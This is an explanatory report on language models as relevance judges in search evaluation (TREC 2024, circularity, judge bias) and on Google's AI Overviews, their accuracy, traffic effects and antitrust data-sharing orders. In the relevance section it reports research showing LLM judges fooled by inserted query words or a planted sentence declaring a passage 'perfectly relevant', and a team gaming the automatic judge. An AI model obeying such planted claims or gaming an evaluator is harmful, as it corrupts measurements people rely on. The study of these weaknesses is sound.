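Suppose human assessors and an automatic judge each rank 20 systems, which form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The assessors rank one system third. The judge, which uses the same language model as that system, moves it to first place and leaves the others in order. This reverses only two pairs, the ones that match the system against the assessors' top two. Tau is therefore (188 − 2)/190 = 0.98, close to perfect agreement, even though the judge picked the wrong winner. With only five systems there would be ten pairs, and the same mistake would give a tau of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

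A high tau may therefore reflect the mix of systems in the competition more than the quality of the judge. Most pairs in a large competition match a good system against a poor one, and almost any judge ranks those pairs correctly, so adding a dozen weak systems raises tau without improving the judge.

In 1998, Ellen Voorhees found that rankings of 33 runs based on different human assessors agreed with a tau of 0.94, although the assessors often disagreed about individual documents. With language models as judges, Thomas and colleagues got between 0.77 and 0.86 for 110 runs, depending on the measure, and tests of UMBRELA gave 0.87 to 0.94. These figures come from different collections, so 0.94 is only a rough ceiling for agreement between models and human assessors.

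### The trial at TREC in 2024

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest direct comparison so far. It used TREC's RAG track, whose retrieval task drew 77 runs from 19 teams. The organisers made relevance judgments in four ways. In the first, NIST's assessors worked alone. In the second, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, and assessors judged the rest without seeing its grades. In the third, assessors saw UMBRELA's grades and could correct them. In the fourth, UMBRELA worked alone.

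On the 27 topics that people judged unaided, the human and automatic rankings of the runs agreed with a tau of 0.89 on nDCG@20 and 0.94 on nDCG@100. Letting people filter or correct the model's work did not bring the rankings visibly closer to the fully human one, although the filtering cut the assessors' reading by about 40%. The organisers concluded that automatic labels can replace manual ones for comparing whole runs, and that the mixed methods were not worth the extra effort. The second conclusion is less certain because each mixed method covered about 30 topics of its own, so differences between the methods could also reflect differences between the topics.

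Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledged several limits. For a single query, tau averaged only 0.55, so the labels are of little use for finding where a system goes wrong. The model was more lenient than the assessors. For a query about what Marius changed in the Roman empire, it gave top marks to a list of clues that described him without naming him, whereas the assessor marked the passage irrelevant. The organisers also lacked the time and money to have a second person label the same topics, which would have shown how much two humans disagree.

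Clarke and Dietz (2024) replied within weeks in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They obtained the data and recomputed tau for the strongest systems only. It was still about 0.85 among the best 60 but fell to 0.51 among the best 20, which means that human and automatic labels ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. The top system under automatic labels ranked fifth under human labels, and the top system under human labels ranked sixth under automatic ones.

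Researchers who publish a new method usually have to show that it beats the best existing ones, so the top of the ranking is the part that matters to them. A second human assessor might not have done better than GPT-4o. Strong systems score close together, so small differences in labels can reorder them whoever does the labelling, and 27 topics is a small sample, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. The data show that GPT-4o's labels and one set of human labels put different systems at the top. Nobody yet knows how often two sets of human labels would also disagree about the top systems on these runs.

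### Circularity

An experiment is circular when the system under test and the judge depend on the same model. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues raised this concern in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023). They found that GPT-3.5 ranked an earlier set of TREC runs much as people had, with a tau of 0.86, but still advised against abandoning human assessors.

A tired or careless human assessor's mistakes affect every system about equally, so they average out over more queries. But if a model judge overrates the documents that a related model tends to rank first, the related system gains a little on every query, and adding queries makes the wrong result look more certain.

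Clarke and his team at the University of Waterloo had tried to exploit this. They pooled the results of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade the documents much as an automatic judge would, and submitted the result as a run. The run ranked fifth under automatic labels and 28th under human ones. An entrant can do this without knowing the exact prompt if they know roughly how the judge works.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar in good faith. They used UMBRELA both to re-order the results of all the submitted systems and to judge the re-ordered results. The table gives Kendall's tau between the automatic and the human rankings.

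| Systems compared | UMBRELA only judges | UMBRELA also re-orders the results |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | – | −0.40 |

A tau of −0.40 among five systems means that the judge reversed seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems had nearly perfect scores, above 0.95, on the automatic labels but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on human labels. The simulation is an extreme case, since judge and ranker used the same labels, and a real team would use a different model or at least a different prompt. But re-ordering with UMBRELA also improved the systems under human labels, so honest developers have good reason to build the judge into their systems. Once they do, its scores no longer distinguish those systems.

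There are signs of this already. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), which describes an entry to the same track two years later, lists "ensemble judging" as a component of the system, along with retrieval and generation. If this component grades documents as UMBRELA does, its developers were openly using a method that Waterloo had used as a demonstration.

The best measurement of the effect with separate models is in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025). All three researchers were at Google DeepMind, and Metzler had also co-written the 2021 proposal. They had several systems re-order the first 100 passages that BM25 found for each of 97 queries from two TREC collections. They also built reference rankings directly from the human labels, adding deliberate errors to some. Google's Gemini models then judged all the results.

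Under human labels, the flawless reference ranking scored an nDCG@10 of 0.892 on the 2019 queries, and the best model-based ranker, a Gemini model, scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the reference ranking scored 0.864 and the Gemini ranker scored 0.947. The judge scored every model-based ranker above the selected reference rankings, reversing the human order. Balog and colleagues call this the first empirical evidence that model judges are biased towards model-based rankers.

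The experiment's results allow a milder interpretation. The reference ranking came from the human labels, so it was bound to do best when scored against them, and a second person's labels would have lowered its score too. When Gemini took over the judging, the score of BM25, which contains no language model, rose by 0.206, while the Gemini ranker's rose by 0.200. Much of the apparent favouritism may therefore be general leniency. But the Gemini ranker started at 0.75 and had less room to rise than BM25, which started at 0.51, so similar gains could still hide a preference. The judge disagreed with people in a way that benefited model-based systems, but it is still unclear how much of this was due to similarity between the models.

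The judge was also insensitive to small differences. Its judgments showed no significant gap between two rankers that differed clearly under human labels (p < 0.001), and they showed significant gaps where human labels showed none.

### The ceiling argument

Soboroff's objection would hold even without favouritism. He argues that a search engine's job is to decide whether documents are relevant, so a model that labels documents for relevance is another search system. Scoring other systems against its labels measures how closely they resemble it.

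If the model wrongly labels a useful page as irrelevant, a better system that finds the page loses marks, while a system that reproduces all the model's labels, including the mistake, gets a perfect score. A collection labelled by one model will therefore tend to make stronger later models look worse than they are. The 2024 labels could already have this problem, because developers can now build on much better models than GPT-4o.

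Soboroff acknowledges that human labels also impose a ceiling, but he accepts it because search systems exist to serve people, which makes human performance a sensible ideal. He encountered the underlying problem in 2001, when he picked "relevant" documents from the pools at random and found that the best systems then looked like the worst. The later explanation was that a relevant document appeared in 11 runs on average and an irrelevant one in 3, so picking at random from the runs favoured documents that most systems found. This lowered the scores of the best systems, which found documents that the others missed.

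The argument is sound for systems near or above the judge's level. It applies much less to weaker systems, which a decent model can rank even if it isn't an ideal judge, and the 0.89 at TREC suggests that it does. Soboroff also allows an exception for a model that has seen human judgments for the topics being tested. Such a model has information that the systems it scores lack, so it can extend those judgments to more documents.

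Soboroff is also one of the TREC study's eight authors, even though the study endorses the method and cites him as an opponent of it.

### Which documents a model overrates

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) examines what kind of mistakes models make when judging relevance. Nine models labelled 4,222 passages from two TREC collections, of which people had judged 33% relevant. GPT-4o labelled 32% to 41% relevant, depending on the prompt, while Cohere's Command-R+ labelled up to 84% relevant. With the simplest prompt, 92% of the passages that GPT-4 rejected were irrelevant by the human labels, but only 56% of those it accepted were relevant.

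The wrongly accepted passages tended to contain the words of the query. Alaofi and colleagues therefore inserted query words into unrelated passages, and many models then labelled them relevant. Some models also labelled a passage relevant when it simply included a statement that it was. To illustrate this, the researchers put a search query and the sentence "this paper is perfectly relevant" under their own title. Website owners have stuffed pages with keywords for as long as there have been search engines, and a judge misled by this would favour search engines that are also misled by it. The models date from 2024 and earlier, and the better ones erred less, so newer models may well resist such tricks. Even so, respectable overall agreement with people can hide such failures, as it did here.

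Model judges also don't all err in the same direction. In the Bing team's test on the 2004 collection, the model was stricter than the assessors. It labelled 44% of the documents irrelevant, compared with the assessors' 33%, and 94% of its "relevant" labels were correct. Researchers therefore have to measure leniency for each model, prompt and collection, because they cannot correct for it with a fixed discount.

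A related worry is that models favour text written by models. Dai and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite passages written by people, and human assessors confirmed that the rewriting had not changed the passages' relevance. Neural ranking models, which match texts by learned representations of meaning, still tended to rank the rewritten versions higher. One suggested cause is that the ranker and the writing model share an architecture and similar training, so the ranker relies on shortcuts in machine-written text. Potthast (2025), in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, likewise states that language models favour generated over authentic content during retrieval. People who write their own pages would then lose places in the rankings to people who have a chatbot rephrase theirs. Human labels would reveal this bias, because a person would give both versions the same grade,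 but labels from a model with the same bias would hide it.

Balog and colleagues tested this with 4,000 passages from a collection that predates modern writing tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged both versions. The rewritten passages received no higher grades than the originals, and if anything slightly lower ones. A neural ranker's scores also hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Dai and colleagues, though both results may be right for the models they used. Neither experiment covers pages that a model wrote from scratch, which are the harder case and increasingly common on the web.

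### Leaked labels and changing models

TREC publishes its labels, so a language model's training data may include them. If so, the model would agree with the assessors partly because it had memorised their labels. Thomas and colleagues checked whether their model could reproduce TREC's documents or labels and found that it did no better than chance. The TREC organisers took new queries from Bing's logs shortly before the 2024 competition, so no labels for them could have leaked into the training data. They still got a tau of 0.89, in line with the results on older collections. Clarke and Dietz accept that leakage does not explain the agreement. The passages were very likely in the training data, but that is also true for the systems under test.

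Dependence on closed models is harder to remove. Bing's study used a private version of GPT-4. UMBRELA uses a model that anyone can pay for, but OpenAI can alter or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the labelling. Published labels do not change, whether people or models made them, so old comparisons remain valid. Problems arise when a new system returns documents that nobody has labelled. Researchers using human labels usually treat these as irrelevant, which is harsh but applies equally to every system. Those using model labels may be tempted to have a model fill the gaps, but if the original is gone, its replacement may be stricter or more lenient. Bing guards against silent changes by relabelling a fixed set of queries every day and checking for differences. Few university groups do anything comparable.

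### What defenders reply

The strongest argument for model judges is their low price. Labelling all 4,222 passages in the experiment by Alaofi and colleagues cost $29.49 with GPT-4 and $2.63 with Meta's open Llama 3 70B, which agreed with people about as well as GPT-4 did. At that price a small laboratory can build a test collection in its own language or subject, which used to require money for human assessors. More labels also make experiments more sensitive. Bing reported that retraining parts of its ranking system on model labels produced about six months' worth of ordinary progress in one step.

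Defenders add that human judges are a poor gold standard. In one study that Thomas and colleagues cite, assessors who saw a document for a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time. Their standards also drift, so that a document seems less relevant after a very good one. A model that reads one document at a time avoids this drift, but models that grade documents in batches drift in a similar way. These findings weaken any claim that human labels are correct in an absolute sense. The worry about circularity remains, however, because human inconsistency does not favour a particular system.

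The charge of uncritical adoption does not fit this part of IR very well, since the main papers all compared the model with human judges. There is now a small literature on checking model judges, including *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025), *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026). Soboroff's example of researchers who skipped the comparison with human labels comes from work on dialogue systems, not search. The charge that model labels can make measurements less reliable fits better, since at TREC they produced a different winner.

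### Safeguards, and the uses the evidence supports

Balog and colleagues propose some rules that would take little effort. The same model should judge every system in a comparison, with the same prompt and settings, and the paper should report all three. Researchers should not use a model only to fill gaps in human labels, because the lenient model would then judge the new system while stricter human assessors judged the old ones. Several models from different families should judge together, and people should check a representative sample. At Bing, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work every week, and when they disagree with the model, staff side with the model about as often as with the assessors.

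In a more ambitious method, the organisers list the facts that a good answer should contain, called nuggets, and a model checks which of them appear. The resulting score is easier to inspect than a single grade. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar, summarises a talk in which Dietz warned that this method may also be circular. If a system can guess the list, perhaps because a similar model wrote it, it can write answers to match.

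When 60 information retrieval researchers met in Australia in February 2025, they disagreed about whether language models should replace assessors, assist them or be kept out of the process. Some expected that automatic labelling would never replace people, while others thought that self-improving systems could surpass them, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. The meeting's report, *Report from the 4th Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval in Lorne* (Trippas, Culpepper et al., 2025), describes human input as the likely gold standard, with automatic procedures as a complement.

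The evidence supports using language models for some judging tasks, but not replacing human judges with them. A model judge can separate strong systems from weak ones in a large, varied set, and it can help a developer decide which of fifty variants deserve a proper test. It can also label training data, as at Bing, if something other than the same model scores the result. A company with millions of ratings from its own searchers can trust a model judge further, because the company can keep checking the model's judgments against those ratings. A model judge should not decide which of two leading systems is better, or score a system that contains the same model or a close relative.

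Other uses are plausible but untested. Soboroff suggests using a model to detect mistakes by human assessors, although he warns that people tend to defer to a computer that questions their judgments. Trippas and colleagues mention private documents that no assessor may read. A model's labels might be the only ones available, but nobody could check them without reading the documents.

The evidence for using language models as judges is weaker outside general web search in English. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that in earlier studies model and human labels produced similar system rankings on nDCG, but not on simpler measures that count the relevant documents in the first ten results. Balog and colleagues note that in law and medicine a model may have more subject knowledge than an untrained assessor, but that errors can have serious consequences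 and the value of model judges remains unclear.

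## Google's AI answers and the orders to share its search data

Most people who read an AI-written search answer probably read one from Google. In May 2024 the company began showing all its US users AI Overviews, written answers that usually sit above the ordinary results, and by October it had extended them to more than 100 countries. In July 2025 it said more than two billion people saw them. AI Overviews appear automatically, but users have to choose AI Mode, a separate page where they converse with Google's Gemini model. Google runs the index, the ranking and the model behind both products, so it controls every point at which an operator can steer an answer.

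### How an answer gets its sources

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes Google as saying that an Overview appears when it "adds additional benefit" beyond ordinary results and the company has "high confidence" in its quality. Google limits Overviews on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing subjects, but it does not publish the criteria. Its model writes each Overview from the pages that query fan-out retrieves. Google says the results are "backed up by top web results" and therefore generally don't make things up as other chatbots do.

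Outsiders can measure how often Google shows AI Overviews only by sending it many queries and recording what it returns. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026. Google wrote an Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 11,500 queries in December 2025 to compare Google's ordinary results, its Overviews, and the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash with access to Google Search. Among the 5,000 real queries taken from Microsoft's ORCAS data, 51.5% produced an Overview. Trending searches are often just the name of a team or a celebrity, which probably explains much of the gap between 13.7% and 51.5%.

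To see how far the sources overlapped, Grossman and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of pages that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If an Overview and the ordinary results each list nine pages and have three in common, they contain 15 different pages between them, and J = 3/15 = 0.2. The average J between Overviews and ordinary results was 0.18. Between Overviews and Gemini's answers it was only 0.11, although Google makes both. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites that Overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same query. Fan-out may explain a good deal of this, since an Overview can draw on the top results of several searches that the user never typed. In that case, "top web results" would be accurate, but not in the way most readers would understand it.

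AI Overviews may well cite better sites than the first page of results as a whole, but worse ones than the few results people used to click. Xu and colleagues scored sites for credibility from 0 to 1, using a published index built from expert and crowd ratings. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, and the first-page links averaged 0.611. Grossman and colleagues, however, found that Overviews were less likely than ordinary results to include popular sites, government bodies and educational institutions. For 53% of queries the top ordinary result came from one of the thousand most popular sites, but only 40% of Overviews listed such a site first. Xu's team counted every link on the first page, about 32 per query, whereas Grossman's counted about nine ordinary results.

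AI Overviews also cited Google's own sites, especially YouTube, more often than ordinary results did. This could be because Google favors its own properties or because video transcripts are useful for answering how-to questions. The data are consistent with either explanation.

### What readers get

Grossman and colleagues sent Google 1,000 debate questions, such as whether immigration laws should be reformed, and a third of the Overviews opened with an affirmative or negative answer. Only 5.6% of Gemini's answers did so. Some of the Overviews set out both sides further down, where a reader in a hurry may not see them.

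The answer can also change when a query is repeated or slightly reworded. When the researchers sent the same query twice, the two lists of sources had a Jaccard similarity of 0.66 for Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. Changing "what is" to "what's", or adding a question mark, changed Overviews much more than ordinary results, and when the sources changed, so did the text. Two people with the same question may therefore read different answers without knowing it.

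Google's rule for when to show an AI Overview is harder to determine, and Google doesn't disclose it. Grossman and colleagues got an Overview for 93.8% of questions about what a given US politician is known for, while Xu and colleagues got one for only 7.5% of trending searches about politics. Showing an Overview and withholding one are both editorial decisions. This evidence doesn't show that Google has slanted an answer to suit its own politics or business, but it does show how hard such slanting would be to detect.

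Audits of accuracy check whether the cited pages support the text and, separately, whether the text is right. Xu and colleagues broke the Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and had a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, compare each claim with all the pages its Overview cited. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 claims and, after settling their few disagreements, agreed with the model on 98. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, conflicted with one another on 1.4%, and did not mention 7.0%. For example, one Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

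Google's Overviews did much worse on health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, which OpenAI built with physicians to test chatbots. An automatic checker judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. The checker was stricter than human coders, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%. A further fifth of all statements were factual claims without any citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

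Xu's team found 11% of statements unsupported and Agnoli's found over 40%, using different tests. Agnoli's team used HealthBench questions, which are long and difficult, with a median of 31 words, and its checker compared each statement only with the pages attached to it. Xu's accepted support from any page the Overview cited. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for short factual queries. Both figures are lower than those in a 2025 evaluation, cited by Xu and colleagues, which found that 50% to 90% of what several web-connected models wrote lacked full support.

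GPT-4.1 graded the text of Overviews against HealthBench's lists of points that physicians wanted in each answer and errors they wanted it to avoid. This is another model judge, but it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and most of the lost accuracy points came from omissions. The physicians wrote their lists with longer chatbot replies in mind, which puts short summaries at a disadvantage. In 94.9% of emergency questions, Overviews told people to seek care with suitable urgency. But where physicians had named a specific dangerous error, 22.2% of Overviews made one. One such error was suggesting blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

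The oddest result is that how well sources supported an Overview had almost no relation to its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may write mostly from its parameters, that it may find citations to fit an answer it has already composed, or that the web pages may be out of date. Whichever is right, an unsupported sentence may still be true, and readers of these health answers could not judge whether to believe a sentence by whether it had a link. This weakens the defence that people can always check the source.

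### Fewer clicks

Few people check the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of a panel's browsing, reports that users clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. These figures cannot show how much of the difference the Overview caused, because people who see Overviews ask different questions from people who don't.

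Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 randomly chosen people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode for every search. In both the control group and the group without Overviews, more than 95% noticed no change or were unsure.

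On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose Overview the extension had removed. The share of searches without any such click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no Overview, as expected if the Overview caused the difference. PPC Land reports slightly larger effects from a June revision of the paper, with 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches without a click.

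The loss occurred mainly when the Overview was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time. Overviews lower on the page made no difference. Clicks on advertisements did not change either, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches is roughly 16%, and it will grow if Google shows them more often.

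The experiment supports none of Google's claims that Overviews save people effort, encourage them to search more, and send websites visitors who are more interested. People with Overviews searched no more often than people without them, and rated the ease of finding information and the quality of results the same. Agarwal and Sen later found no difference in how long visitors stayed on the pages they clicked or how quickly they left.

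Overviews may still help users. A search may end without a click because the person got the answer. Surveys taken after two weeks can easily miss a saving of a few seconds per search, which adds up over billions of searches. Agnoli and colleagues also cite research in which people generally preferred Overviews to ordinary search for their speed and clarity. But people sent to AI Mode abandoned the study in much larger numbers, and some installed other extensions to avoid it, so not everybody wants an answer in place of a list of links.

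### The Wikipedia estimate, and why it shrank

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) tests whether the lost clicks add up to a loss of traffic for a real website, Wikipedia. Because Google launched Overviews in the United States before other countries, the paper compares English articles with versions of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in traffic to the other languages from the change in English, so that anything affecting all of Wikipedia cancels out. Across 161,382 article-language pairs, the paper estimates that daily traffic to English articles fell by about 15%, a figure that has been widely repeated.

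The paper's averages give very different results depending on whether the losses are compared in views or in percentages. The average English article fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242, while the average article in the other languages lost about 21. The difference of 221 is 15% of the English starting figure. But the other editions started with far fewer views, so they lost about 14% of their traffic, against 17% for English. Hindi lost 38% and Indonesian 27%, with no Overviews. A rough comparison of the percentage losses gives a relative fall in English of about 3.5%.

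In an October 2026 revision, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan switched to a proportional model, counted only visits from search engines, and compared the English edition with the German and French ones, which resemble it more closely. Each comparison covers around half a million articles. They now estimate that visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or some 100 million fewer visits a month. They found no similar fall in the months just before the launch. A shorter comparison with Japanese still gives 16.5%, but they treat it only as support for the direction of the effect.

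About 5% is the better figure to quote. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and saw no Overviews for part of the period, so the effect on those who did see them is probably larger. But anything else that hurt English Wikipedia more than the German or French editions after May 2024, such as Americans adopting chatbots sooner, would look the same in these data. The paper's own test shows that the result holds up only under modest departures from parallel trends.

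Evidence about commercial publishers is mostly weaker. Many studies rely on traffic estimates from firms such as Similarweb and Semrush, which model visits instead of counting them. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) identifies published papers whose main findings may be biased because they used such estimates. Xu and colleagues mention the music site Stereogum, which blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Individual reports like these leave out sites that did fine and had no reason to tell a reporter, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

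### Does Google starve its own sources?

Critics and some economists fear a feedback loop, which would run like this:

1. Google writes answers from other people's pages.
2. Readers who get the answer visit those pages less.
3. Publishers lose income, and volunteers lose their audience.
4. They write less, or shut Google's crawlers out.
5. Google has poorer material to answer from, and its answers get worse.

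The randomised experiment makes the drop in visits about as certain as any finding in this field. Sites that depend on advertising very likely lose income as a result, and Xu and colleagues found advertisements on at least half of the pages that Overviews cited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher that lost as many visits as Wikipedia did would lose $11 million to $37 million a year in advertising revenue. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but earlier research suggests that its volunteers contribute more when more people read their work.

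There is less evidence for the later steps of the loop. Some publishers do restrict Google. A setting called Google-Extended lets a site refuse to have its text used to train Gemini or in Gemini's sourced answers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 large publishers, among them the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters, that blocked it and never appeared among Gemini's sources. Overviews also cited blocking sites less than ordinary search did, even though Google says the setting does not apply to Overviews. But these publishers are still writing. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say they did not estimate whether anyone produces less, and none of these studies measures whether Google's answers have got worse for lack of sources. The loop is a reasonable prediction, and researchers have confirmed its early steps. Google has a reason to stop it before the end because it needs the pages, though pressure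 from ChatGPT may lead it to wait longer than is wise. If ranking systems also favour machine-written text, as some experiments suggest, generated pages could fill the gap and hide the damage for a while.

A publisher can do little about this on its own. When Xu and colleagues took their measurements, publishers could keep text out of Overviews only through general controls that also affected a site's place in ordinary search. Stronach reports in *Study*, an article for the trade publication MediaCat UK, that Google has since announced separate controls, which it will test in the UK before releasing them worldwide. The competition lawyer Tim Cowen called them only a first step, since they give publishers no way to earn money from AI use and do little to address enforcement. Agarwal and Sen see a more basic difficulty. If one newspaper withdraws, Google writes the Overview from the others,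 and the newspaper loses its citation along with the clicks. Citations brought only about 8% of all clicks in their data, so a newspaper loses little by withdrawing, but it also gains nothing unless a great many publishers withdraw together.

They are also cautious about paid licences. Licence fees can replace lost advertising income, but not the subscribers a newspaper would have gained from casual readers, and only large publishers can bargain with Google. They would rather regulators pushed for links that people notice.

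### The American case

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, before AI Overviews existed, over contracts under which Google paid Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies to make it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that accompany it. Most people never change a default, so rivals received few queries and too little data on which results people click, which search engines need to improve.

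Mehta's remedies opinion of September 2025 requires Google to share some of that data with "qualified competitors", firms that meet security standards and can show that they intend to compete in search. Makers of AI chatbots can qualify. These competitors get one snapshot of Google's index, which covers the pages Google holds, their addresses, when Google first saw and last crawled them, and a few other items such as a spam score. Google does not have to share its measures of a page's quality and popularity. Competitors also get records of how users interacted with results, which Google uses to build certain ranking systems. Google must supply them with search results for a limited time while they build their own. It may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini app.

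Mehta rejected the measures that would have changed the market fastest. He did not make Google sell Chrome or share its advertising data, and he did not require phones to show users a menu of search engines. He let Google keep paying for default positions, because he feared a ban would hurt the phone and browser companies that depend on the payments. He also thought generative AI had already brought Google serious competition. Market figures for chatbots partly support this view, but Google's share of ordinary search has hardly moved.

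Both sides have appealed. Antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court in July 2026 to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google pay to be the default search engine, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes state enforcers, who argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that people use it because it is better. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its claim that "[c]ompetition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws".

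The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the appeal is still open. Meanwhile, they are arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies. Google says the enforcers want measures that go beyond what Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

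### The European orders

The European Union can act without first proving a monopoly because its Digital Markets Act sets out in advance what the largest platforms must and must not do. One duty is to give rival search engines data on queries, clicks and rankings on fair terms. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must comply. Google must begin sharing anonymised search data by January 2027, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026), which also covers a companion order to open Android phones to rival AI assistants.

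The terms go further than the American ones in some respects. Rivals will receive daily records for five years at prices based on cost (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The records will include the user's location to within an EU statistical district, which typically holds a few hundred thousand people. Search engines and AI chatbots that search the web are eligible (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*).

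As Rijo's title indicates, Google fought to remove more than 90% of the unique queries and lost. Much of the dispute is about these queries. Rivals need help with rare queries, because any engine can answer one that millions of people type. But rare queries are also the ones that identify people, since they contain names, addresses and unusual illnesses. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said that Europeans' private searches "would be exposed to unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation. Google has a commercial reason to say so, but the objection still deserves an answer, since journalists identified a user from the searches that AOL published in 2006.

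A week later, the European Commission found in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) that Google ranks its own comparison shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than other firms' services, which the Digital Markets Act forbids. This finding matters more to the second premise of Claim B than any traffic study, because a regulator made it after an investigation. The decision concerns ordinary search, not AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen note that Overviews may raise the same concern, since Google puts its own answer above other people's pages, but add that their experiment does not establish a breach of competition law.

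### Would sharing data loosen Google's control?

Data sharing works only if a rival gets useful data, uses them to improve its results, and then wins users. The European order provides more useful data, because daily records stay current while a single snapshot of an index goes stale. Neither order does much to help rivals win users. As long as Google is allowed to pay for default positions, a rival with equally good results still has to persuade people to change a setting, and the history of the case suggests that few will.

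The next difficulty is who can use the data. A firm needs engineers and computing power to turn billions of click records into a ranking system, and it needs an index to rank. DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, which license results from Bing, would have to build much more of their own engines before Google's records helped them much. OpenAI is better placed, and The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026) lists it among the firms to get access. An order meant to weaken one dominant firm could therefore help the company that already leads the chatbot market. Neither order creates an index under public control, as funding a public index would.

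A second large competitor would still have some value for readers and publishers. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's for 100 queries, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to higher-ranked results. The overlap was 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between Google's ordinary results and its Overviews. A reader who moves to another engine therefore sees mostly different pages, and a reader who uses two can notice when one of them leaves something out. If publishers had several buyers for their work, they could also refuse one and still be found by readers.

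Sharing the data is unlikely to bring back publishers' clicks, however. The experiment suggests that people click less because a complete answer sits at the top of the page, and an answer from OpenAI or Microsoft would have the same effect. The new entrants mostly offer chatbots, and they have even less reason to send users to other sites. Data sharing may therefore limit Google's power to decide alone what people find, but do nothing for the sites that all the answers depend on.

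The European data will provide the first proper test in 2027. If only two or three very large firms apply for it, the order will have spread control only slightly. It will have done more if small engines use the data, stop depending on Bing and gain users who stay. Regulators could make this more likely by publishing who applies, what each firm pays and how its results change, since competitors have little reason to disclose these things themselves.

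## Grok and its owner's influence on its answers

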